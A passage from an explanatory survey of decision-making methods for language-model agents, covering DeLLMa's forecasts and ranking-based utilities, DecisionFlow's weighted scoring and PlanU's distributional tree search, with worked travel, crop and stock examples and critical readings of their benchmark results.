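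Across 12 combinations of environment, agent and timing, VoS improved on the unaided agent by an average of 7.8 points. It beat the strongest of five earlier triggers in 11 of the 12 combinations, and by an average of 2.9 points across all 12. Training the same system to predict failure instead of gain lowered Gemma's success rate on AppWorld from 73.4% to 69.3%, almost the unaided rate, when the system could look back over a finished attempt. When it had to decide during the attempt, the difference was only 1.1 points, less than the variation between test splits.

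VoS requires access to the agent's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. The model's stated confidence is a poor substitute, since Gemma reported a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of steps. The method also requires a lot of data, because the developer has to re-run the agent from every step of many attempts and repeat this for each new environment, agent and kind of help.

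## DeLLMa: one decision by forecast, ranking and expected utility

Users rarely supply the states, probabilities and utilities that a decision table needs. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gets all three from a language model. The user provides a goal, a list of actions and some background text, such as a market report. The system lists the unknown facts that matter, forecasts them, derives utilities from the model's rankings, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. An ordinary program does the final arithmetic.

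### Listing the unknowns and forecasting them

Suppose the travel assistant uses this method to choose between the refundable and the non-refundable ticket. The model first lists factors that could affect how the purchase turns out, here whether the travel dates hold and whether the fare falls after booking. A fare drop matters because the traveller could cancel a refundable ticket and rebook for less. The model then names a few possible values for each factor. A state consists of one value for each factor, so $k$ factors with $\ell$ values each give $\ell^k$ states. The two ticket factors, with two values each, give four states. The prompt for DeLLMa's crop-planting test has 16 factors with three values each, which makes about 43 million states, too many to list in a table.

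The model then gives each value one of six labels, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program uses a fixed dictionary to turn the labels into numbers, then divides each number by the total for its factor so that each factor's probabilities add up to 1. The labels and numbers below are invented.

| Factor | Value | Label | Number | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel dates | Hold | Likely | 0.8 | 0.67 |
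| Travel dates | Change | Somewhat unlikely | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Fare | Steady | Likely | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Fare | Falls | Unlikely | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The dictionary matters as much as the labels. If the developer had set "likely" at 0.6, the probability that the dates hold would be 0.60, which is the break-even point in the original flight table.

To get the probability of a whole state, DeLLMa treats the factors as independent and multiplies:

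$$P(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P_i(s_i)$$

If the two events are independent, the probability that the dates hold and the fare falls is 0.67 × 0.20 = 0.13. Independence is a reasonable assumption here but a doubtful one for crops, since a poor harvest tends to raise the price. Suppose a crop's price and yield are each equally likely to be 1 or 2. If they are independent, expected revenue (price times yield) is 2.25. If the price is high exactly when the yield is low, revenue is always 2. Assuming independence would then overstate revenue by an eighth, and the error would be larger for some crops than for others.

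### Ranking sampled outcomes

The program next draws states at random from the forecast and pairs each one with every action. Suppose it draws ten states for the traveller, and the dates hold in seven and the fare falls in two. Since she is choosing between two tickets, this gives 20 state-action pairs. One might be "the dates change, the fare stays steady, and she has bought the non-refundable ticket".

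The program shuffles the pairs and gives them to the model in batches. The model ranks the pairs in each batch from best to worst for the user's goal. In the main tests, each action had 64 sampled states and each batch had 32 pairs. Neighbouring batches shared a quarter of their pairs in the crop test and half in the stock test. The shared pairs connect the rankings, so the program can compare pairs that never appeared in the same batch.

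A ranking of 32 pairs implies 496 two-way comparisons. The version called DeLLMa-Pairs uses all of them, while DeLLMa-Top1 uses only the 31 that involve the winner. To turn comparisons into numbers, both versions fit a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests in which each item has a strength $u$ and the stronger item usually wins:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

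The program looks for the strengths that make the observed comparisons most probable and uses them as utilities. Each sampled pair gets its own number. It then averages the numbers for each action over that action's $n$ sampled states,

$$EU(a) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(a, s_i)$$

and chooses the action with the highest average. The probabilities do not appear in this formula because likely states have already turned up more often in the sample.

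### Why every action faces the same states

If the program drew separate states for each action, one action could look better only because its states were more favorable. Suppose apples are worth 8 in good weather and 4 in a drought, pears are worth 7 and 3, and a drought has a probability of one half. Apples are better by 1 in either weather, and comparing both fruits in the same state always shows this. But if the program draws one state separately for each fruit, a quarter of the time it will compare apples in a drought with pears in good weather, and pears will appear better by 3.

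In general, if $A$ and $B$ are the utilities of two actions in a random state, the variance of the estimated difference between them is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

With separate draws, the covariance term is zero. Sharing states is useful when the same events help or hurt both actions, as weather does with crops. It does little for factors that affect only one action, such as the demand for pears.

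Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler version, DeLLMa-Naive, which uses 50 sampled pairs in total, no shared states and one batch. The full method did about as well with eight states per action, which is 16 to 48 pairs in most problems. This comparison does not separate the effect of sharing states from that of overlapping batches.

### What a ranking leaves out

Averaging requires cardinal utilities, as the flight example showed, but the model supplies only rankings. Suppose one traveller values a non-refundable ticket she can use at 10, a refundable ticket at 6 (or 8 if the fare falls) and a wasted fare at 0. Over the ten sampled states, the non-refundable ticket averages 7 and the refundable one 6.4. A more cautious traveller ranks the outcomes in the same order but values the refundable ticket at 9 (or 9.5 if the fare falls). It averages 9.1 for her, so she should buy it.

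Both travellers rank the 20 pairs the same way. The table shows how many of the other 19 pairs each kind of outcome beats if the model ranks all 20 in one batch.

| Outcome | Number of pairs | Others beaten, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable ticket, dates hold | 7 | 16 |
| Refundable ticket | 10 | 7.5 |
| Non-refundable ticket, dates change | 3 | 1 |

The non-refundable ticket beats 11.5 others on average and the refundable one beats 7.5. A Bradley-Terry fit receives the same comparisons for both travellers, so it recommends the non-refundable ticket to both. If the ranking has no errors and the fit treats wins and losses symmetrically, it recommends that ticket whenever the dates hold in more than half of the sampled states. The correct break-even probabilities are 0.64 for the first traveller and 0.91 for the second, but with this ranking the method uses 0.5 for everyone, because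 it picks the ticket that is more likely to turn out better without accounting for how much better.

This would be most dangerous for an agent whose mistakes vary in severity. A wasted fare and an emptied bank account would both come last in a ranking, so the agent would choose an action that is slightly better in nine states out of ten and ruinous in the tenth.

DeLLMa-Top1 has a different bias. Because it uses only the winners, it favours the action with the best possible outcome, even if that outcome is improbable. Suppose the dates hold in only two of the ten states. The top pair in the batch is still the cheap, non-refundable ticket in a state where the traveller can use it, and the fit does not distinguish between the other pairs. DeLLMa-Top1 therefore recommends the non-refundable ticket, although that ticket averages 2 and the refundable one averages 6.4.

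**Where the scale comes from.** Mistakes in the rankings can restore some of the missing information. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$u_i - u_j = \ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)}$$

so a difference of 1 means that $i$ wins about 73% of the time. Suppose that, over many comparisons, the model prefers the usable cheap ticket to the refundable one 60% of the time, and prefers the refundable one to a wasted fare 99% of the time. The differences are 0.41 and 4.60. On a scale from 0 to 10, the refundable ticket is then worth 9.2, close to the cautious traveller's value. The method has recovered a strength of preference, but only by assuming that the model confuses outcomes more often when their utilities are closer, and by exactly the amount in the formula. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes the same assumption about people who compare two answers.

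This scale measures differences in utility relative to how inconsistent the comparisons are. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) uses a similar formula for choices between gambles, with a separate parameter $\beta$ for how sensitive the choice is to a difference in expected utility. Doubling every utility and halving $\beta$ gives the same predicted choices, so comparisons alone cannot determine both $\beta$ and the scale of the utilities. The Bradley-Terry formula sets $\beta$ to 1. This is harmless for one set of utilities, but the numbers from two separate fits are not on a common scale.

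DeLLMa's rankings contain few direct measurements of inconsistency. The 496 comparisons from one ranking cannot contradict each other. With an overlap of a quarter, two neighbouring batches share eight pairs, so the model judges only 28 comparisons twice. Similar pairs within a batch act as partial repeats. If the model mixes up nearly equal outcomes, the averages reflect some of the strength of its preferences, more than they would if it ranked perfectly.

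Perfect rankings also leave some utilities with no finite best value. If a pair wins every comparison, raising its utility always improves the fit. A common remedy is to penalise large values. choix's *Notes on Regularization*, which documents a Python library for fitting such models, recommends adding a small penalty if sparse data prevent the fit from converging. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* instead starts by assuming a bell-shaped distribution of utilities around zero, which has a similar effect. Either choice can influence the spacing between utilities when the comparisons provide little information about it.

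DeLLMa may count likelihood twice. An outcome's utility should not depend on its probability, because the expected-utility average already weights outcomes by probability. But the ranking prompt in the crop test shows the model its own likelihood labels next to the sampled pairs. In one published example, the model justified its top choice partly by noting that a continued drought was very likely. If the model weighted each outcome's utility by its probability, the average would apply that weight again, and states with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would in effect count as 0.84 and 0.16. Leaving the labels out of the ranking prompt would avoid this.

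### Results on crops and stocks

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on two kinds of decision. In the crop test, a Californian farmer with ten acres chooses one fruit to plant. The model receives a summary of a US Department of Agriculture report from September 2021 and each fruit's current price and yield. The right answer is the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. In the stock test, an investor buys one stock on 1 December 2023 and sells it on 29 December. The model receives 24 months of prices, and the right answer is the stock with the highest return. Each test has 120 problems, each with two to seven options.

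With GPT-4, DeLLMa chose correctly in 73.3% of the crop problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly. The costs were similar, at $0.09 to $0.37 per decision for DeLLMa and $0.21 for o1-preview. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the method, because the two results come from different models. All of these models are long out of date, so the scores show how the method performed with models of its time.

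*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more informative comparison because it lists scores for several methods on the same model, GPT-4. GPT-4 got 27.5% of the crop problems right when asked directly, and 38.3% when prompted to name the unknown factors, judge how likely they were and then decide. With DeLLMa-Pairs, it got 70.0% right. The prompt that scored 38.3% shares many of DeLLMa's steps but leaves the model to weigh the outcomes itself. Most of DeLLMa's improvement therefore comes from ranking sampled outcomes and the calculation that follows.

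DeLLMa also uses much more computation than asking GPT-4 directly. For a problem with four fruits, it called GPT-4 ten times and processed about 42 times as much text. Taking a majority vote over five direct answers did not help on the crop problems, because GPT-4 tended to give the same answer each time.

To check the rankings, the researchers compared each model's preferences between pairs of outcomes with those of human annotators. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 70.4% of the time, Gemini 1.5 69.6% and Claude 3 65.3%, while two annotators agreed with each other 77.5% of the time. The annotators were the researchers themselves, and they judged only which of two outcomes was better. The study therefore does not show whether the gaps between the fitted utilities are the right size, or whether a farmer would agree with the rankings.

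The DeLLMa paper also presents the method as easier to audit, since a user can inspect the forecasts, rankings and utilities behind a choice. One of its examples shows why that inspection is necessary. The choice was between planting apples and grapefruit, and apples turned out to be correct. At the prices and yields in the prompt, an acre of apples earned $4,636 and an acre of grapefruit about $11,100. GPT-4, asked directly, did this multiplication and chose grapefruit. DeLLMa's top-ranked pair was planting apples in a year when their price rises and their yield stays the same. Apple revenue would have to rise by about 140% to match grapefruit's current revenue, and nothing in the description of the state suggests an increase that large. The information in the prompt therefore does not support the ranking, even though it led to the correct choice.

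### How much the forecasts contribute

The researchers worked out what had happened to each factor and compared the forecasts with those outcomes. The expected calibration error was 0.062 for GPT-4, 0.064 for Gemini 1.5 and 0.142 for Claude 3. These errors are low, but when exactly one of three values comes true, a forecaster who knows nothing about the factor can get an error of zero by giving each value a probability of one third.

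DeLLMa also reports the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of $-\ln P$ for the values that came true. Lower is better, and unlike calibration error, it improves whenever a forecast gives more probability to the right value. GPT-4 scored 1.11, Gemini 1.5 scored 1.09 and Claude 3 scored 1.20. Giving each of three values a probability of one third scores $\ln 3 = 1.10$. If the reported figures are averages per factor with natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's and Gemini 1.5's forecasts were about as informative as equal probabilities, and Claude 3's were worse.

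An ablation, a test that removes or alters one part of a system, supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues reran the crop problems with equal probabilities in place of the forecast. They also tried removing one factor at random and adding some redundant or irrelevant ones. These runs used 16 sampled states per action instead of 64, which explains the lower scores.

| Forecast | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
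|---|---|---|---|
| DeLLMa's own | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Equal probabilities | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| One factor removed | 55.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| Unhelpful factors added | 56.7% | 35.8% | 45.8% |

With GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, discarding the probabilities led to two fewer correct decisions out of 120. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that DeLLMa is robust to poor forecasts, but it also means that the test gives almost no evidence that the forecasts helped these two models. Most of the benefit seems to have come from asking the model to rank concrete scenarios, whether or not they were likely. If the likelihood labels stayed in the ranking prompt during this test, the forecasts may still have influenced the decisions through the rankings.

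Claude 3's score fell by ten decisions when equal probabilities replaced its forecasts, even though those forecasts were the worst of the three models'. Its score also fell by six decisions when the researchers added unhelpful factors. The ten-decision drop may therefore be due more to a general sensitivity to changes in the procedure than to any useful information in the forecasts.

### Seven fruits in one year

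The 120 crop problems are much less varied than their number suggests. Each offers a different set of two or more fruits from the same seven (apples, avocados, grapes, grapefruit, lemons, peaches and pears), and all use the same report and the same harvest. Seven fruits have $2^7 = 128$ subsets, and leaving out the empty set and the seven single fruits gives 120. Chen and colleagues break down the GPT-4 results by the number of fruits on offer.

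| Fruits on offer | Problems | Random choice | GPT-4 asked directly | DeLLMa-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 50.0% | 61.9% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 35 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 77.1% |
| 4 | 35 | 25.0% | 17.1% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 21 | 20.0% | 0% | 76.2% |
| 6 | 7 | 16.7% | 0% | 14.3% |
| 7 | 1 | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 120 | 30.4% | 27.5% | 70.0% |

The fruit that earned the most that year is the right answer in every set that contains it. There are $2^6 - 1 = 63$ such sets, so knowing the best fruit is enough to solve more than half of the problems. Someone who knew it and guessed at random on the other 57 would score 68.6% on average. Knowing the second-best fruit as well would solve another 31 problems and guarantee a score of at least 78.3%, which is higher than DeLLMa's best result.

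A single mistake also has a large effect. A system that ranked the worst fruit first but ordered the rest perfectly would fail all 63 problems that include that fruit. The gap between DeLLMa and o1-preview is 48 problems, so one or two misjudged fruits could account for it. This helps explain how GPT-4 did worse than chance when asked directly. In two of the three failures that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, it multiplied the current price by the current yield and chose the fruit with the higher result. If that year's figures are misleading, the same error recurs across many problems, and adding more problems does not make the test more reliable.

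DeLLMa solved 16 of the 21 problems with five fruits but only one of the eight with six or seven. The best of the seven fruits is the correct answer to seven of those eight problems, so DeLLMa missed it in at least six. Yet it must have chosen that same fruit in at least ten of the five-fruit problems. Its choice depended on which other fruits were available, although the expected revenue from planting a fruit does not. The shuffled batches and the larger number of factors in bigger problems may explain this.

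The stock problems have the same structure. They use every set of two or more from AMD, Disney, GameStop, Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and SPY (a fund that tracks the US stock market), all over the same month. Someone who knew only which one rose most, and guessed in the problems that didn't include it, would again score 68.6%, compared with DeLLMa's 64.2%. The researchers found that DeLLMa-Top1 did better than DeLLMa-Pairs, and suggest that GPT-4's rankings below its first choice were mostly noise. Chen and colleagues list the two scores as 62.5% and 61.7%, a difference of one problem.

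The researchers chose December 2023 to keep the answers out of GPT-4's training data. The crop results date from 2022, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training. Both tests also count a decision as right only if it turned out best. But buying the non-refundable ticket was right given a 0.7 chance that the dates would hold, even if they later changed. Such luck averages out over many unrelated decisions, but the decisions in these tests all depended on one harvest or one month of trading.

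### Scoring the options directly

DeLLMa did not need to infer utilities from rankings for crops, because the farmer's goal is revenue, which a program can calculate in each state from the price and the yield. *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) calculates utility directly, using a function that the developer writes in advance. The function must consist of sums and products of separate quantities, and the model estimates the expected value of each one. If price and yield are independent for a given fruit, the expected revenue is the expected price times the expected yield. Unlike a ranking, this method preserves how much better one outcome is than another, but somebody has to know the utility function.

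DecisionFlow has the model construct the scoring function instead. It works in four steps:

1. The model extracts the relevant attributes of each option from the text, such as a crop's expected yield or a patient's chance of survival.
2. It gives each attribute a weight for its importance, and the system drops those with little weight. In the crop test, it kept the top three factors for each fruit.
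3. The model turns the remaining attributes into numbers and combines them in a formula, together with any constraints, such as being able to treat only one patient.
4. It chooses the option with the highest score and writes an explanation.

If $r_{ij}$ is the score of option $i$ on attribute $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight, the total is

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_{ij}$$

In a medical triage example, one patient scores 0.6 for urgency (weight 0.9) and 0.1 for the chance of survival (weight 0.85), for a weighted total of 0.625. The other patient scores 0.9 on both, each with a weight of 0.9, for a total of 1.62, and receives the treatment.

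Unlike a ranking, these numbers give the size of each difference, but the model makes them up, and nothing ties them to the gambles the user would accept. In the triage example, even the weight on survival differs between the two patients. The formula also adds the scores, which suits attributes that contribute separately, but crop revenue is price times yield. Adding the scores puts a fruit with 0.9 for price and 0.2 for yield ahead of one with 0.5 for both (1.1 against 1.0), while multiplying them reverses the order (0.18 against 0.25). The formula contains no separate probabilities for states, so the total is an expected utility only if the scores already average over what might happen.

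Chen and colleagues tested the method on DeLLMa's two sets of problems. The table compares it with asking the same model directly.

| Model | Crops, direct | Crops, DecisionFlow | Stocks, direct | Stocks, DecisionFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0% | 72.2% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 55.0% | 31.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4 | 27.5% | 74.5% | 27.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.8% | 76.7% | 26.7% | 64.7% |

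On crops, DecisionFlow raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 32 points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 3. A majority vote over several direct answers gave Llama part of the same gain with less computation, reaching 56.7%. Qwen2.5-7B, asked directly, was right on the seven-fruit problem and on six of the seven problems with six fruits, so it had probably identified the best fruit already. With DecisionFlow, it got the seven-fruit problem wrong in all three runs. As with DeLLMa, a different assessment of one or two fruits is enough to change these scores a lot.

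The number of factors the system keeps also has a large effect. With GPT-4o on crops, it scored 76.7% when keeping the top three, 52.5% with two, 45.8% with one and 59.2% with all of them. The headline result uses the best of these settings, which were compared on the same 120 problems, so it probably overstates how well the system would do on new decisions. Some baselines are uncertain too. For GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning on crops, one table gives 56.7% and another 31.7%.

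Three annotators reviewed each step of the method in 80 cases and found the most errors in the scoring and filtering step, where the model assigns values and drops information. The model can also make the wrong final choice, as in one published example where it calculated totals of 1.26 and 1.17 and then chose the option with 1.17. DeLLMa avoids this mistake by having a program make the final choice.

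### DeLLMa on a newer model

Chen and colleagues also ran DeLLMa on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after the version of GPT-4 in the original tests.

| Method with GPT-4o | Crops | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 50.8% | 26.7% |
| DeLLMa-Pairs | 27.5% | 34.2% |
| DeLLMa-Top1 | 44.2% | 26.7% |

On crops, both versions did worse than asking the model directly, and DeLLMa-Pairs fell below random choice. On stocks, DeLLMa-Pairs gained 7.5 points, compared with 34 with GPT-4. The researchers who ran these tests were presenting a competing method, and they do not state how many states they sampled or how much the batches overlapped. Fewer samples would lower the scores, as they did in the original study. Even so, a developer cannot assume that DeLLMa's advantage carries over to a newer model. GPT-4o is several generations old, and a current model may have learned the outcomes of both tests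 from its training data. A convincing test would need decisions whose outcomes are not in that data.

DeLLMa also makes only one decision at a time. When *PlanU* (2025) applied DeLLMa to plans with several steps, its accuracy fell as the plans grew longer.

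## PlanU: planning several steps when actions can fail

Most errands take several actions, some of which can fail, such as a payment that does not go through. *PlanU* describes a system for such tasks. It tries out sequences of actions, records the results and favours the actions with the best average result. The possibility that an action fails is a form of environmental uncertainty. The system must also handle model uncertainty, since a language model may describe the same situation in different words.

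### From one decision to several

Planning research usually models such a task as a Markov decision process. The agent takes an action in its current situation. Chance then determines the next situation, and the agent may receive a reward, a number that measures how good that step was. The return is the sum of the rewards up to the end of the task. Many planners multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies in the future. Researchers call the situations "states", but the agent can often see which state it is in, whereas the states in a decision table are facts it doesn't know.

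Let $Q(x,a)$ be the expected return of taking action $a$ in situation $x$ and then choosing as well as possible until the end:

$$Q(x,a) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,\Bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a')\Bigr]$$

This has the same form as expected utility. The possible next situations $x'$ take the place of the states, and the utility of each is the immediate reward $r$ plus the value of the best action available from there.

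Suppose the travel assistant has to book a flight and then a hotel, and each attempt works 80% of the time. If it fixes both actions in advance, it succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If it has time for three attempts and checks each result before choosing the next action, it can retry a failed booking and succeeds 89.6% of the time. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) shows that planning while acting always does at least as well as planning everything in advance.

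### Monte Carlo tree search

A task with many possible situations is too large for an exact calculation of $Q$. Monte Carlo tree search estimates it from samples instead. The search builds a tree that starts from the current situation and branches with each action. As *GLIDE* (2026) describes, it keeps two numbers for every action, a count of how often it has tried the action and the average return that followed. It repeats four phases until it runs out of time or computing budget:

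1. Selection: starting at the root, it follows the action with the highest score in each situation until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds a new situation to the tree.
3. Simulation: it carries on from there to the end of the task, or to a step limit, to find out what return results.
4. Backpropagation: it updates the count and the average of every action along the path.

The score in the selection phase has to balance actions that have done well against actions that the search has hardly tried. *SYMPHONY* (2026) gives the standard formula, known as UCT:

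$$\text{average return} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the search has tried this action, $N$ is the number of visits to the situation it branches from, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and the search has tried booking through the airline ten times, with an average return of 0.6, and through a travel site twice, with an average of 0.4. The scores are 0.85 and 0.96, so the search tries the travel site next. Because $\ln N$ keeps growing, every action eventually gets another trial. As these trials continue, the averages converge to the correct values.

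### Why the most frequent outcome misleads

*RAP* (Reasoning via Planning), described in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), was an early combination of this search with a language model. The model proposes actions and predicts the situation each one leads to, so the whole search runs without contact with the real environment. The same model also supplies the rewards (*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, 2026). To reduce prediction errors, RAP has the model predict what would happen next several times and keeps the most frequent answer.

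A search that keeps only the most frequent outcome of each action works when an action always has the same result. *PlanU* uses a small investment task to show what goes wrong otherwise. Stock A gives a sure profit of 0.9. Stock B gives a profit of 1 with a probability of 60% and nothing otherwise, so its expected profit is 0.6. The search treats B's profit of 1 as certain, so it prefers B and earns 0.3 less per purchase on average than it would with A. It would predict the same profit for B if the probability were 51% or 99%.

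RAP, DeLLMa and two prompting methods all did badly on this task. Telling the model to consider uncertainty did not fix the problem. DeLLMa may have failed because it relies on rankings. B has the better outcome in 60% of the states, but only by 0.1, and a ranking does not record the size of the difference. The task is a single choice between two actions, so it illustrates the error but does not show how common it is.

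PlanU avoids the error by giving each action its own node in the tree, separate from the situations that follow. Buying B can then lead to two situations, one with a profit and one without, and the action's value weights both by how often they occur. PlanU takes each next situation and each reward from the environment, not from the model's predictions. The model therefore doesn't have to state probabilities or utilities, since PlanU uses the frequencies in its trials instead of stated probabilities, and the designer of the environment has already decided what counts as a good outcome.

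### Storing a distribution of returns

PlanU estimates the whole distribution of each action's returns and stores it as about 50 quantiles. If an action's 10% quantile is 0.2, for example, a tenth of its returns are below 0.2.

When PlanU adds an action to the tree, it has no returns for that action yet, so it sets every quantile to the probability the language model gives the action's text. This lets the search begin with actions that are likely under the model. However, this probability is not an estimate of the return, and longer actions tend to start with lower values because it is a product of token probabilities. The rewards gradually correct these values.

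The correction uses quantile regression. Let $\theta$ be the stored value of the quantile at level $\tau$, $y$ the return that the agent has just observed and $\alpha$ the step size. In its simplest form the rule is

$$\theta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \theta + \alpha\,\tau & \text{if } y > \theta \\ \theta - \alpha\,(1-\tau) & \text{if } y < \theta \end{cases}$$

A high quantile moves up a lot after a good result and down a little after a bad one, and a low quantile does the reverse. Suppose an action has three quantiles that all start at 0.6, the step size is 0.1, and the agent observes a return of 1 and then 0.

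| Quantile | Start | After a return of 1 | After a return of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The three values have started to spread. A quantile stops drifting when its upward and downward moves balance, which happens when a share $\tau$ of the returns lies below it. For stock B, the lowest 20 of 50 quantiles therefore settle near 0 and the other 30 near 1, so their mean is 0.6, the correct expected profit. PlanU uses a smoothed version of this rule, in which small errors cause small moves. For an action in the middle of a plan, the target is the reward plus the discounted quantiles of the next action, so the quantiles for earlier steps reflect the spread of later results.

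### A bonus for unfamiliar situations

PlanU replaces the UCT score with

$$\text{mean of the quantiles} + c_1\,\frac{\text{novelty}(x)}{n}$$

where $n$ is again the number of times it has tried the action and $c_1$ is 0.25. To measure novelty, PlanU runs a numerical encoding of the situation's description through two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights. PlanU trains the other to reproduce the first one's output for the situations it has visited, so the outputs differ most for unfamiliar situations. The encoding gives similar numbers to descriptions with the same meaning, such as a person to the right of a table and a table to the left of a person. This keeps PlanU from treating a change of wording as a new situation.

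All actions available in a situation share its novelty value. If that value is 0.8, an action tried once gets a bonus of 0.2 and one tried four times gets 0.05. Unlike the UCT bonus, this bonus doesn't grow while an action goes untried, so the search may never return to a good action that fails on its first few trials through bad luck. UCT's guarantee that the averages converge therefore doesn't apply to PlanU, and the PlanU paper offers no proof of its own.

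### The mean ignores the spread

Although PlanU stores a whole distribution, its default score uses only the mean. This makes the score risk-neutral, so a sure 5 scores the same as an even chance of 10 or nothing. The researchers also tried other ways to compute a score from the quantiles. The table applies them to the stock task, along with a cautious rule that PlanU does not include.

| Score | Stock A | Stock B | Preferred |
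|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |
| Median | 0.9 | 1 | B |
| Mean plus variance | 0.9 | 0.84 | A |
| Mean plus the gap between the 10% and 90% quantiles | 0.9 | 1.6 | B |
| Average of the worst 20% of results | 0.9 | 0 | A |

Using the median repeats RAP's mistake. The two scores that add a measure of spread favor unpredictable actions. This can help while the search is exploring, but it favors risk if the same score is used to make the final choice. In the researchers' tests, the mean ranked first or second.

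The last row is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction $\tau$ of the results. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tree searches that choose by this measure. Trinh and colleagues tested the searches without a language model in five simulated environments, each with a safe option and a risky one. In one, the agent chooses between a long safe route and a short one where wind may blow it off a cliff. Ordinary searches, which store only averages, repeatedly took options with a good mean and a bad worst case. The new searches did better on the worst results and had fewer disasters. Trinh and colleagues prove that, for a plan of fixed maximum depth, the error in the estimated value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ simulated runs, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs. The proof applies CVaR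 separately at each step of the plan, which can give a different result from applying it once to the result of the whole plan.

Whether an agent should use such a measure depends on what the rewards represent. If they are utilities based on the user's comparisons of gambles, they already include her attitude to risk, and the mean is the right score. If they are sums of money or points chosen by a programmer, an agent that maximizes the mean may take risks that she would refuse. PlanU's rewards are of the second kind. In its kitchen environment, the agent earns 1 point for delivering the correct dish and loses 0.1 for delivering the wrong one, and nobody measured whether a person would weigh these outcomes that way.

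Attitude to risk cannot make a difference in some of the tests. In Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks in a given order, an agent gets a single reward of 1 for finishing. Apart from any discount for delay, its return is either 0 or 1, so the mean is the probability of success and determines the whole distribution. The quantiles add no information, but they could still help the search learn faster or more steadily, which is how the researchers explain their benefit. Trinh and colleagues found that searches that store only averages remained competitive on expected return in random environments. A search therefore does not need to store a distribution to handle actions that sometimes fail, as long as it samples the different outcomes and averages them.

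### Results in Blocksworld

The Blocksworld tests used tasks that need at least two, four, six or eight actions. Every action had a 20% chance of failing, in which case nothing changed. The table gives success rates with Mistral-7B, a small open model. With chain-of-thought, the model reasons in writing and then produces a plan. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) introduced LATS, a tree search that uses feedback from the environment and has the model reflect in writing on its failures. *PlanU* created RAP-D and RAP-E by replacing RAP's tree search with searches designed for uncertainty.

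| Method | 2 steps (37 tasks) | 4 steps (76) | 6 steps (145) | 8 steps (143) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 51.4% | 27.6% | 13.1% | 0% |
| DeLLMa | 59.5% | 9.2% | 4.1% | 0% |
| RAP | 89.2% | 51.4% | 16.6% | 0% |
| RAP-D | 97.3% | 63.2% | 32.4% | 10.5% |
| RAP-E | 100% | 59.2% | 33.8% | 8.4% |
| LATS | 94.6% | 68.4% | 35.2% | 7.7% |
| PlanU | 100% | 80.3% | 55.9% | 21.7% |

At six steps, PlanU leads LATS by 20.7 points. Each figure has a statistical error of about 4 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the size of the lead depends heavily on the language model.

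| Model | 6 steps: PlanU | 6 steps: best rival | 8 steps: PlanU | 8 steps: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 55.9% | 35.2% | 21.7% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 42.8% | 23.8% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.5% | 44.8% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.1% | 21.9% | 18.2% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.8% | 34.1% | 39.2% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.2% | 32.8% | 37.8% | 23.8% |

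With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the only one of the three small models trained to reason at length, PlanU solved one more six-step task than RAP-E and tied with RAP at eight steps. The last three rows show larger gaps at six steps, but there the researchers compared PlanU only with chain-of-thought, a simpler tree search and plain RAP. They left out RAP-D, RAP-E and LATS, the strongest of the other methods at six steps with the smaller models. All of these models now have successors.

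On four-step tasks, PlanU succeeded about as often with Llama-3.1-8B (84.2%) as with GPT-4.1 (82.1%). This suggests that the search, not the quality of the model's suggestions, limited the results on these tasks.

### When retrying is enough

A failed action in Blocksworld leaves the blocks where they were, so the action that was best before the failure is still best after it, unless time is running out. Because all four types of action fail equally often, the shortest plan remains the best one. An agent could therefore ignore the failure rate, as long as it noticed failed steps and retried them.

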